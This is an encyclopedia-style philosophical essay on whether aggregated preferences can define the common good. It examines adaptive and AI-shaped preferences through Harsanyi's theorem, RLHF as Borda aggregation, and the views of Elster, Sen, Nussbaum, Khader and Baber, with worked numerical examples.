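# Adaptive and AI-Shaped Preferences: Can Aggregated Preferences Define the Common Good?

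## What it means to define the common good by people's preferences

The common good is whatever a community's laws, institutions and shared projects ought to serve on behalf of all its members. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what it consists of. One modern answer defines it by people's preferences. On this view, we find the good of the group by learning how each person ranks the available options and combining the rankings by some rule. Economists and utilitarian philosophers developed the theory, and AI researchers have since adopted versions of it to decide how a system that serves many people should behave.

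Preferences depend partly on the lives people have had. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone holds it only because better options were, or seemed, out of reach. A preference is AI-shaped when someone would not hold it, or would hold it less strongly, without an AI system's influence. If the common good is defined by adding up preferences like these, the conditions that produced them may count as good.

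### Substantive and procedural conceptions

Aristotle thought a city existed so that its citizens could live well, which meant acting nobly and taking part in public life. Jaede, in *The Concept of the Common Good*, reports the widely held view that a different idea took hold in the seventeenth century, when Thomas Hobbes defined the good as whatever a person desires. Jeremy Bentham later described the common good in terms of the greatest happiness of the greatest number.

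A substantive conception names what the common good contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Common Good* lists typical examples in a modern democracy, including roads, courts, public schools, clean air, civil liberties and other facilities that citizens owe one another because these serve interests they all share. Someone with such a list could judge a society without asking its members what they want.

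A procedural conception doesn't specify in advance what the common good contains. In *Determining the Common Good*, Blum argues that the common good consists in the output of a political system whose procedures meet certain standards. Citizens must be able to take part as equals, and the system must respond to the interests they assert and act on them efficiently. On this view, if the system meets these standards, its decisions are the common good, and no independent list of goods can show them to be wrong.

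Adding up preferences fits neither description neatly. The rule for adding is a kind of procedure, and it can be stated without naming any particular good. But it doesn't require anyone to take part. An economist with good enough survey data could work out the answer alone, and a proceduralist who cares about debate and equal standing would not accept that answer as a decision. Jaede, following the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, therefore treats aggregative conceptions as a separate class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that the total satisfaction of desires is fundamentally a conception of the common good, because it makes no reference to what members of a community owe each other. The looser usage is now widespread, though, and the dispute about adaptation arises whichever usage one adopts.

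### Which preferences go into the sum

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. People can report it in a survey or a comparison test (a stated preference), or an observer can infer it from what they choose (a revealed preference). Economists have long favoured revealed preferences. Many designers of recommender systems do too, assuming that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding. But a choice ranks only the options on offer, so if a girl's village has no school, her choices don't show whether she would want to attend one.

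Preferences also differ in what they take into account. A welfare preference ranks outcomes only by how they affect the person's own welfare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with an all-things-considered preference, which also includes moral and social concerns, and shows how the two can differ. If asked, most users may say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers tells a company something about its users' immediate enjoyment, but not whether those users, thinking also of the writers, believe the company should build the chatbot.

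A preference-based collective target is a goal, for a policy or an AI system, defined as the result of aggregating preferences of any kind.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The most influential argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, began from premises that many people find hard to refuse. Put in plain words, they are:

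- Each person ranks uncertain prospects consistently, in the sense of expected utility theory. One can then give every outcome a number, its utility for that person, and the person prefers whichever prospect has the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.
- The ranking for society as a whole is consistent in the same sense.
- The social ranking respects unanimity. If everyone finds two prospects equally good, so does society; in stronger versions, if everyone prefers one prospect, society prefers it too.

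From these it follows that the social ranking must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here W is the social utility of an outcome, U₁ to Uₙ are its utilities for the n people, and w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because an impartial judge would assume she was equally likely to be any of the n people.

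*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example to show why individual utilities are added. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each of them and a coconut 0. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of a banana and a 20 percent chance of a coconut. Her utility for the apple is then 0.8. Suppose the same test gives Bob a utility of 0.4 for a strawberry. On the social scale, a coconut for each scores 0 and a banana for each scores 1.

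In one coin toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann and Bob each have the same chances in both tosses, so by unanimity the tosses are equally good. They can be equally good only if "both get their fruit" scores as much as "only Ann does" and "only Bob does" added together. With weights of one half each, that score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

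The proof takes each person's utility function as given before the choice. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, discusses the economist Amartya Sen's complaint that the standard theorem starts from one particular set of utility functions, so even the weights depend on that set. Mongin added the condition that the social ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two, and proved that a single set of weights can then serve for every possible set of utility functions. But producing a ranking still requires choosing one set of utility functions, and the theorem doesn't determine which one to use if the policy under discussion will itself change what people want.

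A toy case shows how a change in one person's preferences can change which option counts as the common good. Suppose two people have equal weights and their utilities are on a common scale. A new school is worth 1 to the first, who would attend it, and spending the money elsewhere is worth 0.6 to the second. Building the school gives the higher total. After years in which nobody builds it, the first person loses interest, and its value to her falls to 0.5. Spending the money elsewhere now gives the higher total, although Harsanyi's premises still hold and the school would teach her exactly as much as before.

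The adaptation problem calls into question the use of people's wants as the measure of their well-being, not the adding up of individual measures. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem assumes nothing about the nature of well-being. Someone who thinks that health and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them could let U₁ to Uₙ measure those instead, and the weighted sum would still follow if the premises held for these measures.

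### Aggregation in AI systems

Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings. Raters compare replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A program uses many such comparisons to fit a score for every possible reply, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They designed it for a single human teacher, but in practice companies pool ratings from many people.

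The fitting step assumes that raters share one scale of quality, u, and that their answers depart from it only by chance. It models the probability that a rater prefers reply a to reply b as e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). Real raters want different things, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores then rank the replies exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count would. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of replies drawn uniformly at random, and a program free to fit any scores, so a real training run only approximates the result.

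Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it. In an example with three voters and four replies, voters 1 and 2 rank the replies A, B, C, D, and voter 3 ranks them B, C, D, A.

| Reply | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

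B wins, although two out of three voters put A first. Equivalently, if we pick a voter and a rival reply at random, the voter prefers B to its rival seven times in nine, and A to its rival six times in nine.

The Borda count aggregates preferences, but unlike Harsanyi's sum, it uses points that depend on positions in a ranking and carry no direct information about how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from richer families. Most users say they would rather see something other than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If 80 users in 100 are richer and lose 1 unit of utility each from seeing the information, while the other 20 gain 10 units each, the sum of utilities favours showing it by 200 to 80. The Borda count still favours leaving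 it out, because most users prefer that.

The company may have adopted this rule without anyone choosing it or even noticing it. Some recent work aims to make the choice openly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of methods for learning voting rules from data, lists RLHF, recommender systems and platform governance as settings where the "electorate" arrives as a stream of data. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) go further and model a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that takes in people's preferences and returns a collective choice. They write it as f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a user's query, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, and Y is the output. In their example, a chatbot advises school pupils on university courses, and the stakeholders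 include education authorities, parents' associations and universities. Researchers can then test the system against standard requirements for voting rules, such as that nobody should get a worse result by taking part. Bachmann and colleagues say they do not mean to reduce democracy to aggregating preferences, and they expect some decisions to need councils where people can first form an informed view.

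In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should tolerate, such as the possible outputs of a chatbot. Each person reports a utility for every option and a threshold above which she finds an option acceptable. One of their safeguards lets a minority block an option that all its members rank near the bottom, and larger groups can block more options. But a person who finds the option acceptable cannot help block it, which is sensible if her acceptance is genuine. Her report would look the same if she had merely got used to the option, and the minority would then lose a member where it most needs protection.

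### Evidence of the good, or the good itself

People who want policy or AI to follow aggregated preferences may be making either of two claims, and conflating them causes much confusion. The evidence claim is that preferences are a good source of information about what benefits people, since people usually know their own lives better than officials or engineers do. The definition claim is that an outcome is good for the group because of how it ranks in the aggregated preferences, and that there is no separate fact about the group's good for those preferences to be evidence of.

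Suppose a patient tells her doctor that her leg no longer hurts, and the doctor takes this as evidence that the leg is healing. If the doctor then learns that the nerve is dead, the doctor stops relying on the report. If "a healthy leg" meant "a leg nobody complains about", the dead nerve would be no reason to reconsider whether the leg was healthy.

Blum applies the definition claim to politics, describing citizens as holding "defining power" over the common good. He contrasts this with a view he traces to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, that the common good rests on objective criteria and voting is a way to find them. Blum dismisses that view because no procedure is certain to find them. This seems too quick as a reply to the evidence claim, which requires votes to be informative but not infallible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as evidence in AI training, writing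 that the preferences developers collect are typically "simply *information* as to what we truly care about". Raters are often asked questions such as which reply follows the instructions better, and their answers don't state what they want from life.

The objection from adaptation is strongest against the definition claim. Someone who holds the evidence claim can say that adapted preferences are bad evidence and look for better evidence. But the objection still has some force against her, because averaging over many people only cancels errors that point in different directions. If a whole group has lowered its hopes, the error remains after averaging, and she needs another source of information to detect it.

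### The objection, step by step

1. Suppose that the common good is, by definition, whatever comes out on top when a suitable rule aggregates everyone's preferences.
2. People's preferences can change because of what has happened to them, without any gain in knowledge or judgement. In the deprivation form of the objection, people who have long lacked schooling, safety or a say in their own affairs stop wanting them. In the AI form, a system that people use comes to shift their wants, perhaps towards whatever it supplies.
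3. The rule counts the changed preferences like any others, because a ranking carries no record of how the person came to hold it.
4. An arrangement that harms people can therefore come out on top because of its own effect on what they want.
5. But an arrangement does not become good for people by bringing them to stop minding it. So the definition in step 1 is wrong.

Step 2 is a factual claim, and how often it holds is an empirical question. The older form of the claim concerns deprivation. The philosopher Jon Elster made the fable of the fox famous in this debate as an example: the fox decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. In this form, the harm usually comes first, and whoever later adds up the preferences may have had no part in it. In the AI form, the system that is supposed to satisfy people's preferences may itself change them. In either case, more facts will not always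 undo the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that a preference adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment need not be better informed than the one it replaced, so correcting only for ignorance would not obviously restore the earlier one.

There are three main responses to this argument. Objectivists accept it. They hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and they would define the common good by these things. Defenders of preferences either dispute step 5, because they doubt that anyone else is entitled to overrule what people want, or amend step 1 to use corrected preferences, which are those a person would have without specified faults such as false beliefs or the effects of manipulation. Proceduralists drop step 1 and rely instead on a fair decision process in which people can question each other's wants as well as state their own. Zhi-Xuan and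 colleagues lean toward this view, proposing that AI systems follow standards for their social roles that the people affected have agreed on.

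## The objectivist argument from preferences adapted to deprivation

Several objectivists argue from the observation that people who go without something for long enough often stop wanting it. The argument grew out of work that Amartya Sen and Jon Elster published in the 1980s, although neither listed what is good for people. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later did, and the philosopher Serene Khader then tried to specify more precisely which preferences the argument applies to.

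### The fox and the grapes

Utilitarians judge an arrangement by how far it satisfies people's wants. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) asked why anyone should use that measure for justice and social choice when a process that pre-empts the choice may have shaped the wants themselves. A utilitarian would see no loss in denying the fable's fox the grapes, since the fox no longer wants them. But he calls them sour only because he is convinced he won't get any. Elster concludes in the title chapter that it is difficult to justify the allocation by pointing to the fox's preferences. The allocation produced those preferences, so citing them in its defence is circular.

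*Sour grapes* (1982), an earlier version of the chapter, raises the problem for every variety of utilitarianism, including those that measure how strongly people want things and those that use only their rankings. Replacing Harsanyi's sum with a voting rule would not avoid it.

In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, Richard Holton finds two complaints in the book. The first is that want satisfaction may give no guidance. If people's wants adapted completely to whatever they got, every policy would satisfy them, and a government told to satisfy wants would have no reason to choose one policy over another. The second is that the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he managed without them. Only the second complaint requires a standard for what is good for the fox besides what he wants now.

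Elster distinguished adaptation from learning, and he did not object to preferences that change through learning. Someone who tries a new way of life and comes to value it has usually changed permanently, whereas an adaptive preference changes back when the options do. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, mentions his example of people who prefer the city while they live in the city and the country while they live in the country. If the fox wanted the grapes again as soon as someone lowered the vine, that would be a sign of adaptation.

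He also set apart deliberate character planning. A Stoic who sees that wealth is out of reach may train herself to stop wanting it, and Elster thought this could make her more free. It is hard to say exactly how she differs from the fox, since both changed their wants to fit what they could get. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster's book and rejects them all:

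- The fox's change is purely causal. But the Stoic's training has causes and effects too, unless she has escaped the laws of physics.
- The fox's change is unconscious. But most people's desire for food or sleep also arises without any conscious planning, and nobody thinks it makes them less autonomous.
- A drive changed the fox's wants, while the Stoic acted on a preference about what to prefer. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife brought up to be obedient does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of disobedient wants, and this leads her, without noticing, to suppress her dislike of the dishes. A preference about her preferences did the work, and few people would call the result a gain in autonomy.

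Colburn proposes instead that adaptation is covert, meaning that the person must be unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they hung too high. The Stoic, by contrast, can know exactly why she no longer wants to be rich.

Elster's notion concerns how a want came about and, as Ingrid Robeyns points out in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, makes no reference to any objective idea of well-being. Nussbaum argues that too many adjustments therefore count as bad under it. Children who wish they could fly drop the wish, and are probably better for it. A short man gives up on being a basketball star. Nussbaum herself once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. All of these people adjusted to what they could not have, without planning to. Elster was thinking of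 cases like feudalism, under which people did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum says he needs an account of what people have a right to in order to explain why the peasant's adjustment was bad and the opera lover's was not, but he doesn't give one.

### Sen's contented poor

Sen starts with people who want little because they have had little. Robeyns quotes him as saying that someone hungry, homeless and ill can still rank high in happiness or desire-fulfilment if she has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". What seems feasible to people affects what they dare to want and which deprivations hurt them. Nussbaum reports one of his examples, a 1944 health survey near Calcutta in which widows complained far less than widowers, though the widows tended to be worse off.

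If doing well consisted in having one's desires satisfied, then a malnourished woman whose few desires were all satisfied would be doing well. She is not doing well, so doing well must consist in something else, or at least something more. Sen objects that utilitarian arithmetic "gives sanctity to that distortion". He asks instead about capabilities, people's real opportunities to do or be things, such as being nourished.

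Elster's fox once wanted the grapes and gave them up, but Sen's cases also include people who may never have had a larger want to lose, such as a woman who has been short of food and schooling since childhood. Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, notes that Sen, unlike Elster, cites the need of "underdogs" to survive. A person who has to get through each day may be wise not to spend it longing for what she cannot have. If so, her small desires are not a sign of bad reasoning, and an objection based on the fox's irrationality would not apply to her. Sen can still object to using her desires to measure how she is doing.

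### Jayamma, Vasanti and the list of capabilities

Nussbaum tests these ideas on women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children from her own wages. She also did all the housework. She did not protest or think any of this wrong. She accepted it as the way things were and spent no time wishing for anything else.

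Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She always thought the beatings were bad, but she saw them as part of a woman's lot and did not think of herself as having rights that he was violating. After leaving him, she came to hold firm views on the subject and began helping other battered women go to the police. Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

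Nussbaum describes two stages in such changes. People come to see that their situation is bad, and that they have a right to a better one. Vasanti needed only the idea of a right, but Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh first needed to see that something was wrong. Asking these women in a survey whether they wanted their conditions to change might therefore have picked up Vasanti's unhappiness and missed Jayamma's situation altogether.

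Nussbaum uses the cases to argue against two extremes. Subjective welfarism treats all existing preferences as equal and bases social choice on aggregating them in some way. She thinks it implies that an unjust wage structure should stay because Jayamma has accepted it. What she calls Platonism gives actual desire no role in justifying what is good. She thinks this shows too little respect for what people have learned from their own lives. The women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back, and she wants this to carry some weight in justifying the changes.

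Nussbaum's solution is a list of central capabilities that a political system should secure for every citizen, including health, bodily integrity, literacy, political liberties and the right to hold property on equal terms with men. When a society chooses its basic principles, a preference against an item on the list gets no weight if it comes from habit, but a preference for an item counts even if it comes from habit. Nussbaum openly accepts this asymmetry. She thinks no rule about how preferences arise could identify which ones should count, so one may as well say plainly which goods matter. There is a separate dispute about who has the standing to write such a list.

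Nussbaum's list aims to make people able to do certain things, but they may decline to do them. A woman with a secure right to work, for example, can still stay at home. Nussbaum tells of Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil herself but vehemently opposed a campaign to make all women wear it.

Desire also helps justify the list, but only in a supporting role. Nussbaum wrote little about property in early versions because she associated property rights with American libertarians who opposed redistribution. She gave property a more prominent place after women in India told her how much owning land in their own names mattered to them. She also observes that women who learn to read do not want to become illiterate again, which looks like Elster's pattern of learning rather than adaptation. By contrast, people who get used to living close to nature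 seem able to get used to living without it, which makes her less confident about the list's item on animals and the natural world.

A weakness of the argument from irreversibility is that a change can be hard to undo without being an improvement, as with taking up smoking. Nussbaum's evidence is not only that the women would not go back, but also that they spoke of delight in what they had gained. But she admits that her stories come from women in self-help groups and make change look easier than it is. The stories also offer little evidence about men, who may have adapted to privilege just as thoroughly.

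### Khader's definition and her three warnings

Nussbaum's list invites an obvious worry. Outsiders who arrive with a list may see damaged preferences wherever people live differently from themselves. Khader's account tries to keep the objectivist standard while guarding against this. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book of the same name, gives her definition. For Khader, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

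1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. We believe she might be persuaded to change it after examining it critically and experiencing better conditions.

On Khader's account, an adaptive preference need not be irrational or unconscious, or involve belittling an option one once wanted. A woman may have thought hard about her situation and still have an adaptive preference. Khader also avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she does not want to portray people as mere products of their circumstances.

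Robeyns quotes a second version from later in the book, in which the third condition is that we do not think the person would have formed the preference under good conditions. The two versions give different answers for a woman of eighty who sees no point in reading, who would have loved it had she gone to school, and whom nobody could now persuade. Her preference is adaptive on the later version but not on the earlier one. The earlier version suits a development worker deciding whom to approach, but the later one seems better for deciding whether a preference should count in a social choice, since a person's stubbornness in old age has little to do with whether deprivation distorted her wants.

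Khader warns of three mistakes an outsider can make. One is to treat a choice as a full preference when the person is only making the best of a bad situation. Another is to overlook a trade-off that circumstances have imposed. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger her husband by refusing unprotected sex. She accepts the risk to keep her income and physical safety, not because she prefers it in itself.

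The last mistake is to confuse difference with deprivation by failing to see that people can flourish in an unfamiliar way of life. A grown woman who hands her wages to her parents might regard the arrangement as the centre of a good life, and it might give her security and affection that a visitor lacks. The visitor might nevertheless conclude that she had never learned to want independence. To avoid this mistake, Khader keeps her conception of flourishing vague and minimal, because she expects more agreement across cultures about the basics than about the details.

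Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism. Perfectionism is the view that institutions may promote a conception of human flourishing. A practitioner who suspects that a group has adaptive preferences first tries to find out, with its members, how the preferences affect their lives. Together they work out what flourishing would require in the group's situation and look for a way to achieve it. The practitioner may learn that the preferences were sensible responses to bad options, in which case only the conditions need to change.

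Khader also criticises Sen and Nussbaum for suggesting that deprived people generally fail to desire their own good. She thinks they fail to desire it only in some areas of life. Nussbaum's example of Jayamma fits this view, since Jayamma accepted unequal pay but fiercely defended her bodily integrity. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees that the point is important but doubts that earlier writers missed it. The reviewer also asks why Khader calls a preference adaptive when it is a reasonable choice under bad conditions and nothing is wrong with the preference itself.

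Khader admits that the difficult cases for her theory are people who take part in the discussion, understand the alternatives and still do not want to flourish in the relevant sense. Under the earlier version of her definition, their preferences are not adaptive, because nobody expects to persuade them. That version therefore depends on a prediction about what people would want in better circumstances. Someone who thinks the good consists in corrected preferences could accept most of her recommendations without agreeing that flourishing is good independently of those preferences.

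### A road or a school

We can extend the earlier example of two people and a school to an invented village of 100 adults, 60 men and 40 women, that can afford either a road or a girls' school. Suppose we can measure everyone's utilities on a common scale and count them equally. Each man values the road at 5 and the school at 3. Each woman values the road at 2 and the school at 10. The village puts off the decision, and over years without a school the women's wants adapt until each woman values the road at 3 and the school at 2.

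| | Each of 60 men | Each of 40 women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| School, before | 3 | 10 | 580 |
| Road, before | 5 | 2 | 380 |
| School, after | 3 | 2 | 260 |
| Road, after | 5 | 3 | 420 |

The school wins by 580 to 380 at first, and later the road wins by 420 to 260. Only the women's wants have changed. If some of the men had denied the women schooling so that the village would build a road, the count would now favor their choice.

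A smaller drop in the women's wants would have been enough for the road to win. The men prefer the road by 2 points each, or 120 points in all, so the school wins only if the women prefer it by more than 3 points each. Suppose the value they place on the school had dropped from 10 to 4 and their value for the road had stayed at 2. Every woman would still rank the school first, but the road would win by 380 to 340. A survey that asked only which project people preferred would show no sign of the women's adaptation, even though that adaptation had changed the result.

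Giving the women's utilities extra weight would solve that milder case but not the one in the table, where every villager prefers the road and any weighted sum with positive weights must therefore favour it. A majority vote does no better, and with two options the Borda count gives the same result. The road would win by 60 votes to 40 before the women's wants adapted and by 100 to none afterwards. A vote is harder to sway by lowering people's wants, but only because it does not measure how much the school mattered to the women.

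A utilitarian might object that the table compares only a road with a school, and that she could compare whole histories instead. If the village had built the school at the start, the total would have been 580. If it waits and builds the road, the total is only 420. So if utilities are comparable across the two histories, she too can condemn the deprivation. This is a good reply to the example, but it depends on the numbers. Suppose the women had learned to take great pleasure in the road and came to value it at 8. The road would then score 620, more than the school's 580, and the comparison of histories would also favour the deprivation. Anyone who still objects to the deprivation has to deny that the women's pleasure in the road makes up for what they lost.

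Khader's warnings may also apply to this example. The table shows that the women's values changed but not why. Perhaps several of them now want a road because they lost children on the way to a distant clinic. Their new preference would then reflect a terrible trade-off, which better information about schooling would not remove. We would have to ask the women before concluding that deprivation had dulled their wants.

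### From a misleading sum to an independent good

Suppose that deprivation did dull the women's wants, and that the sum therefore gives the wrong answer. It does not yet follow that the common good is independent of preferences. To call the road the wrong choice, we have to appeal to something besides what the women want now. We could appeal to what they wanted before their wants adapted, or to what they would want if they had seen a good school at work and were not afraid of their husbands. Or we could say that being able to read is good for girls whatever anyone wants. The sum of present wants gives the wrong answer on all three views, but only the last view is objectivist.

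The girls who would have gone to the school are not among the 100, and the road may trouble us partly because nobody counted them. To separate this worry from adaptation, we can imagine an evening school for the women themselves. The arithmetic is the same, and the women still vote against something they once wanted badly.

Objectivists therefore need a further premise, which they have supported in several ways. They can cite Sen's cases of lifelong deprivation against the appeal to earlier wants. If the women had never wanted a school, there would be no earlier preference to restore, but we would still think it bad for them that they could not read. This seems right, though it does not answer the appeal to better-informed wants.

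Nussbaum's main argument is against that appeal. She tries to show that economists and philosophers who correct preferences before counting them bring in values of their own. Harsanyi, for instance, wanted to count a person's "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she were fully informed, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that state of mind is. Vasanti was terrified of her husband, and Jayamma had always assumed that men control the household's money. If we say that a proper state of mind excludes fear and requires a sense of one's own worth, we have already relied on ideas about how people ought to live.

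Nussbaum illustrates the point with a case from SEWA, an association of self-employed women in Ahmedabad. Its members gained the confidence to try new things by watching videos in which poor women like themselves worked in health care. It is natural to say that these videos corrected the women's preferences. Videos can also teach women to stay in the house all day and put up with abuse, which nobody would call a correction. According to Nussbaum, we distinguish the two cases because we believe that self-respect and economic independence are good, and no purely formal rule would distinguish them in the same way.

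A defender of preferences could answer that a video teaching women that they were made for abuse tells them something false. It is debatable whether this answer identifies a factual error or makes a value judgement. Even if Nussbaum is right about the videos, she has shown only that correcting preferences requires some values. These might be few, such as freedom from intimidation, and fall well short of a list that includes property and political participation. Donald Bruckner, Dale Dorsey and H. E. Baber have defended preferences against arguments of this kind.

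The most direct support for the premise is an argument from intrinsic worth, which Nussbaum takes from Sen. If someone cannot get the nourishment she needs, that matters in itself, not only because she minds it. People whose government had reliably adapted them to a very low standard of living would be content, but Nussbaum says the bare fact that human beings were living without basic capabilities should be enough to concern us. This case works more by showing most readers that they already believe the premise than by deriving it. It will not persuade someone who thinks the contented people have lost nothing. That view is hard to hold about malnutrition but easier to hold about taking part in politics, so the argument may support some items on the list more firmly than others.

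Objectivists can also argue that everyone accepts some adaptations as harmless, such as giving up the wish to fly, and so needs a way to tell the village women from the disappointed opera singer. Elster's tests concern how the change came about, and on those tests the cases look alike. A list of central goods distinguishes them. This is an advantage, but a defender of corrected preferences can try to make the same distinction by asking what each person would want on reflection, knowing what was possible. The singer would presumably still be content with her life, and many of the women would presumably want the school.

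Nussbaum's account of the good gives some weight to what people want. She writes that if the vast majority of people, over a long period, did not desire the capabilities on her list, there might still be some arguments that the capabilities were good for them, but one important political reason would be lost. So she needs only the premise that a person can be worse off for lacking something she doesn't want, and that this can be a reason for politics to provide it. That is enough to defeat a definition of the common good as the sum of existing wants, and it doesn't require claiming that desire is irrelevant.

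### Objectivist arguments about AI

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, applies this kind of argument to an economy in which AI can do a large share of the valuable cognitive work. Measuring benefit by revealed preferences assumes that those preferences form independently of the system that satisfies them, and Ruan argues that AI undermines this assumption. A recommender or an assistant can change people's options and persuade them while responding to their choices. It could become very good at satisfying "wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". An assistant might also pursue someone's stated goal faithfully while gradually making her less able to reconsider it.

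Ruan proposes to define the value of an AI system, a company or a policy by how much it adds to the lasting capabilities of people and communities to flourish, within social and environmental limits, compared with what would have happened without it. The definition also considers who gains and who loses, and it requires that people be able to understand the consequences of their choices, refuse or leave a service, and revise their own aims.

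The proposal allows some adding up, but only above certain floors. In one of Ruan's examples, a large gain in convenient entertainment should not automatically make up for the destruction of a community's basic health. A single aggregate objective can hide such losses, and Ruan thinks the danger grows when a powerful system optimises the objective at scale. In the village, such a floor might guarantee every girl some schooling before anyone compared 420 with 260. The women's adapted wants could then affect how the village used any money left over, but not whether the girls got that schooling.

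The paper is a conceptual argument and contains no new experiment on whether AI systems change what people want. It also covers more than AI training, since Ruan criticises prices, profits and national income along with revealed preferences. Someone who only wanted to correct preferences could accept much of the case against induced wants. Ruan contrasts an induced preference with an informed and revisable commitment that the person endorses on reflection, which is close to what defenders of corrected preferences would ask for. The distinctively objectivist claim is that severe ill health, coercion and isolation are not made good just because a market clears.

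The argument also changes when it is applied to AI, because an AI system could change what people want while leaving all their old options open. Elster distinguished wants that someone else deliberately induces from sour grapes. The system's influence alone doesn't make a want suspect. Suppose that one pupil comes to love mathematics because of an AI tutor, and another loses interest in her friends because of a companion app. AI shaped both pupils' preferences, perhaps to the same degree. An objectivist can welcome the first change and regret the second because she thinks that knowledge and friendship are good for people. Someone who doesn't want to rely on a list of goods has to find the difference in how the preferences changed, or in what the pupils would endorse on reflection.

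## The defence of preferences, as they stand or corrected

Defenders of preferences try to explain what is wrong with the village women's situation without relying on a list of goods. Some think deprived people's preferences are less faulty than objectivists suppose, and would count them as they stand. Others accept that some preferences are faulty and would correct them before adding them up. Both groups hold that what is good for a person ultimately depends on what that person prefers.

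### Settling for less without wanting less

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that critics such as Nussbaum confuse preference with desire. They treat a desire as something a person feels, a yearning that hurts when it goes unmet. For Baber a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, and a person can have it without feeling anything. Jayamma, the brick worker who put up with lower pay than the men, did not yearn for a better job. Baber thinks she would have jumped at one, and reconstructs her ranking, from best to worst:

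1. a better job and no frustration
2. her present job and no frustration
3. her present job and frustration

The first option isn't available, so she sensibly stops fretting and takes the second. If well-being meant having no unmet desires, losing the desire would help her as much as getting the job. Baber thinks it wouldn't, because the woman still prefers the better job and doesn't have it. Baber compares this with her own diet. She no longer craves bread and cheese, but she would eat them if they didn't make her gain weight, so a convincing low-calorie Stilton would make her better off.

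Elster thought that a preference is probably adaptive if it changes back when the options do. Baber draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour, arguing that if the fox jumps for the grapes as soon as he can reach them, he preferred them all along and had only deceived himself about it.

On this reading, Vasanti preferred a home with beatings to destitution, but never preferred the beatings themselves. She believed, reasonably but wrongly, that these were her only options, and she left when it turned out that her own family would take her back. The women of Andhra Pradesh learned that they could get clean water, and Baber sees no sign that they would earlier have said they disliked it. Baber contrasts these women with the hostages in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, one of whom begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. The hostages did not take the better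 option when it appeared, so their preferences had changed. Baber thinks such changes are rare among deprived women too.

In one global survey, a third or more of women in 19 countries agreed that a husband may sometimes beat his wife, which looks like evidence against Baber. She suspects that many were reporting the local code of conduct, since the question was whether a husband "is justified", and someone who knows only one code may not separate what it permits from what is right. In Nigeria, the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013, and across countries, secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting it. These figures fit Baber's view that information makes the difference, but they fit Nussbaum's view about as well, because schooling can change what people value as well as what they know.

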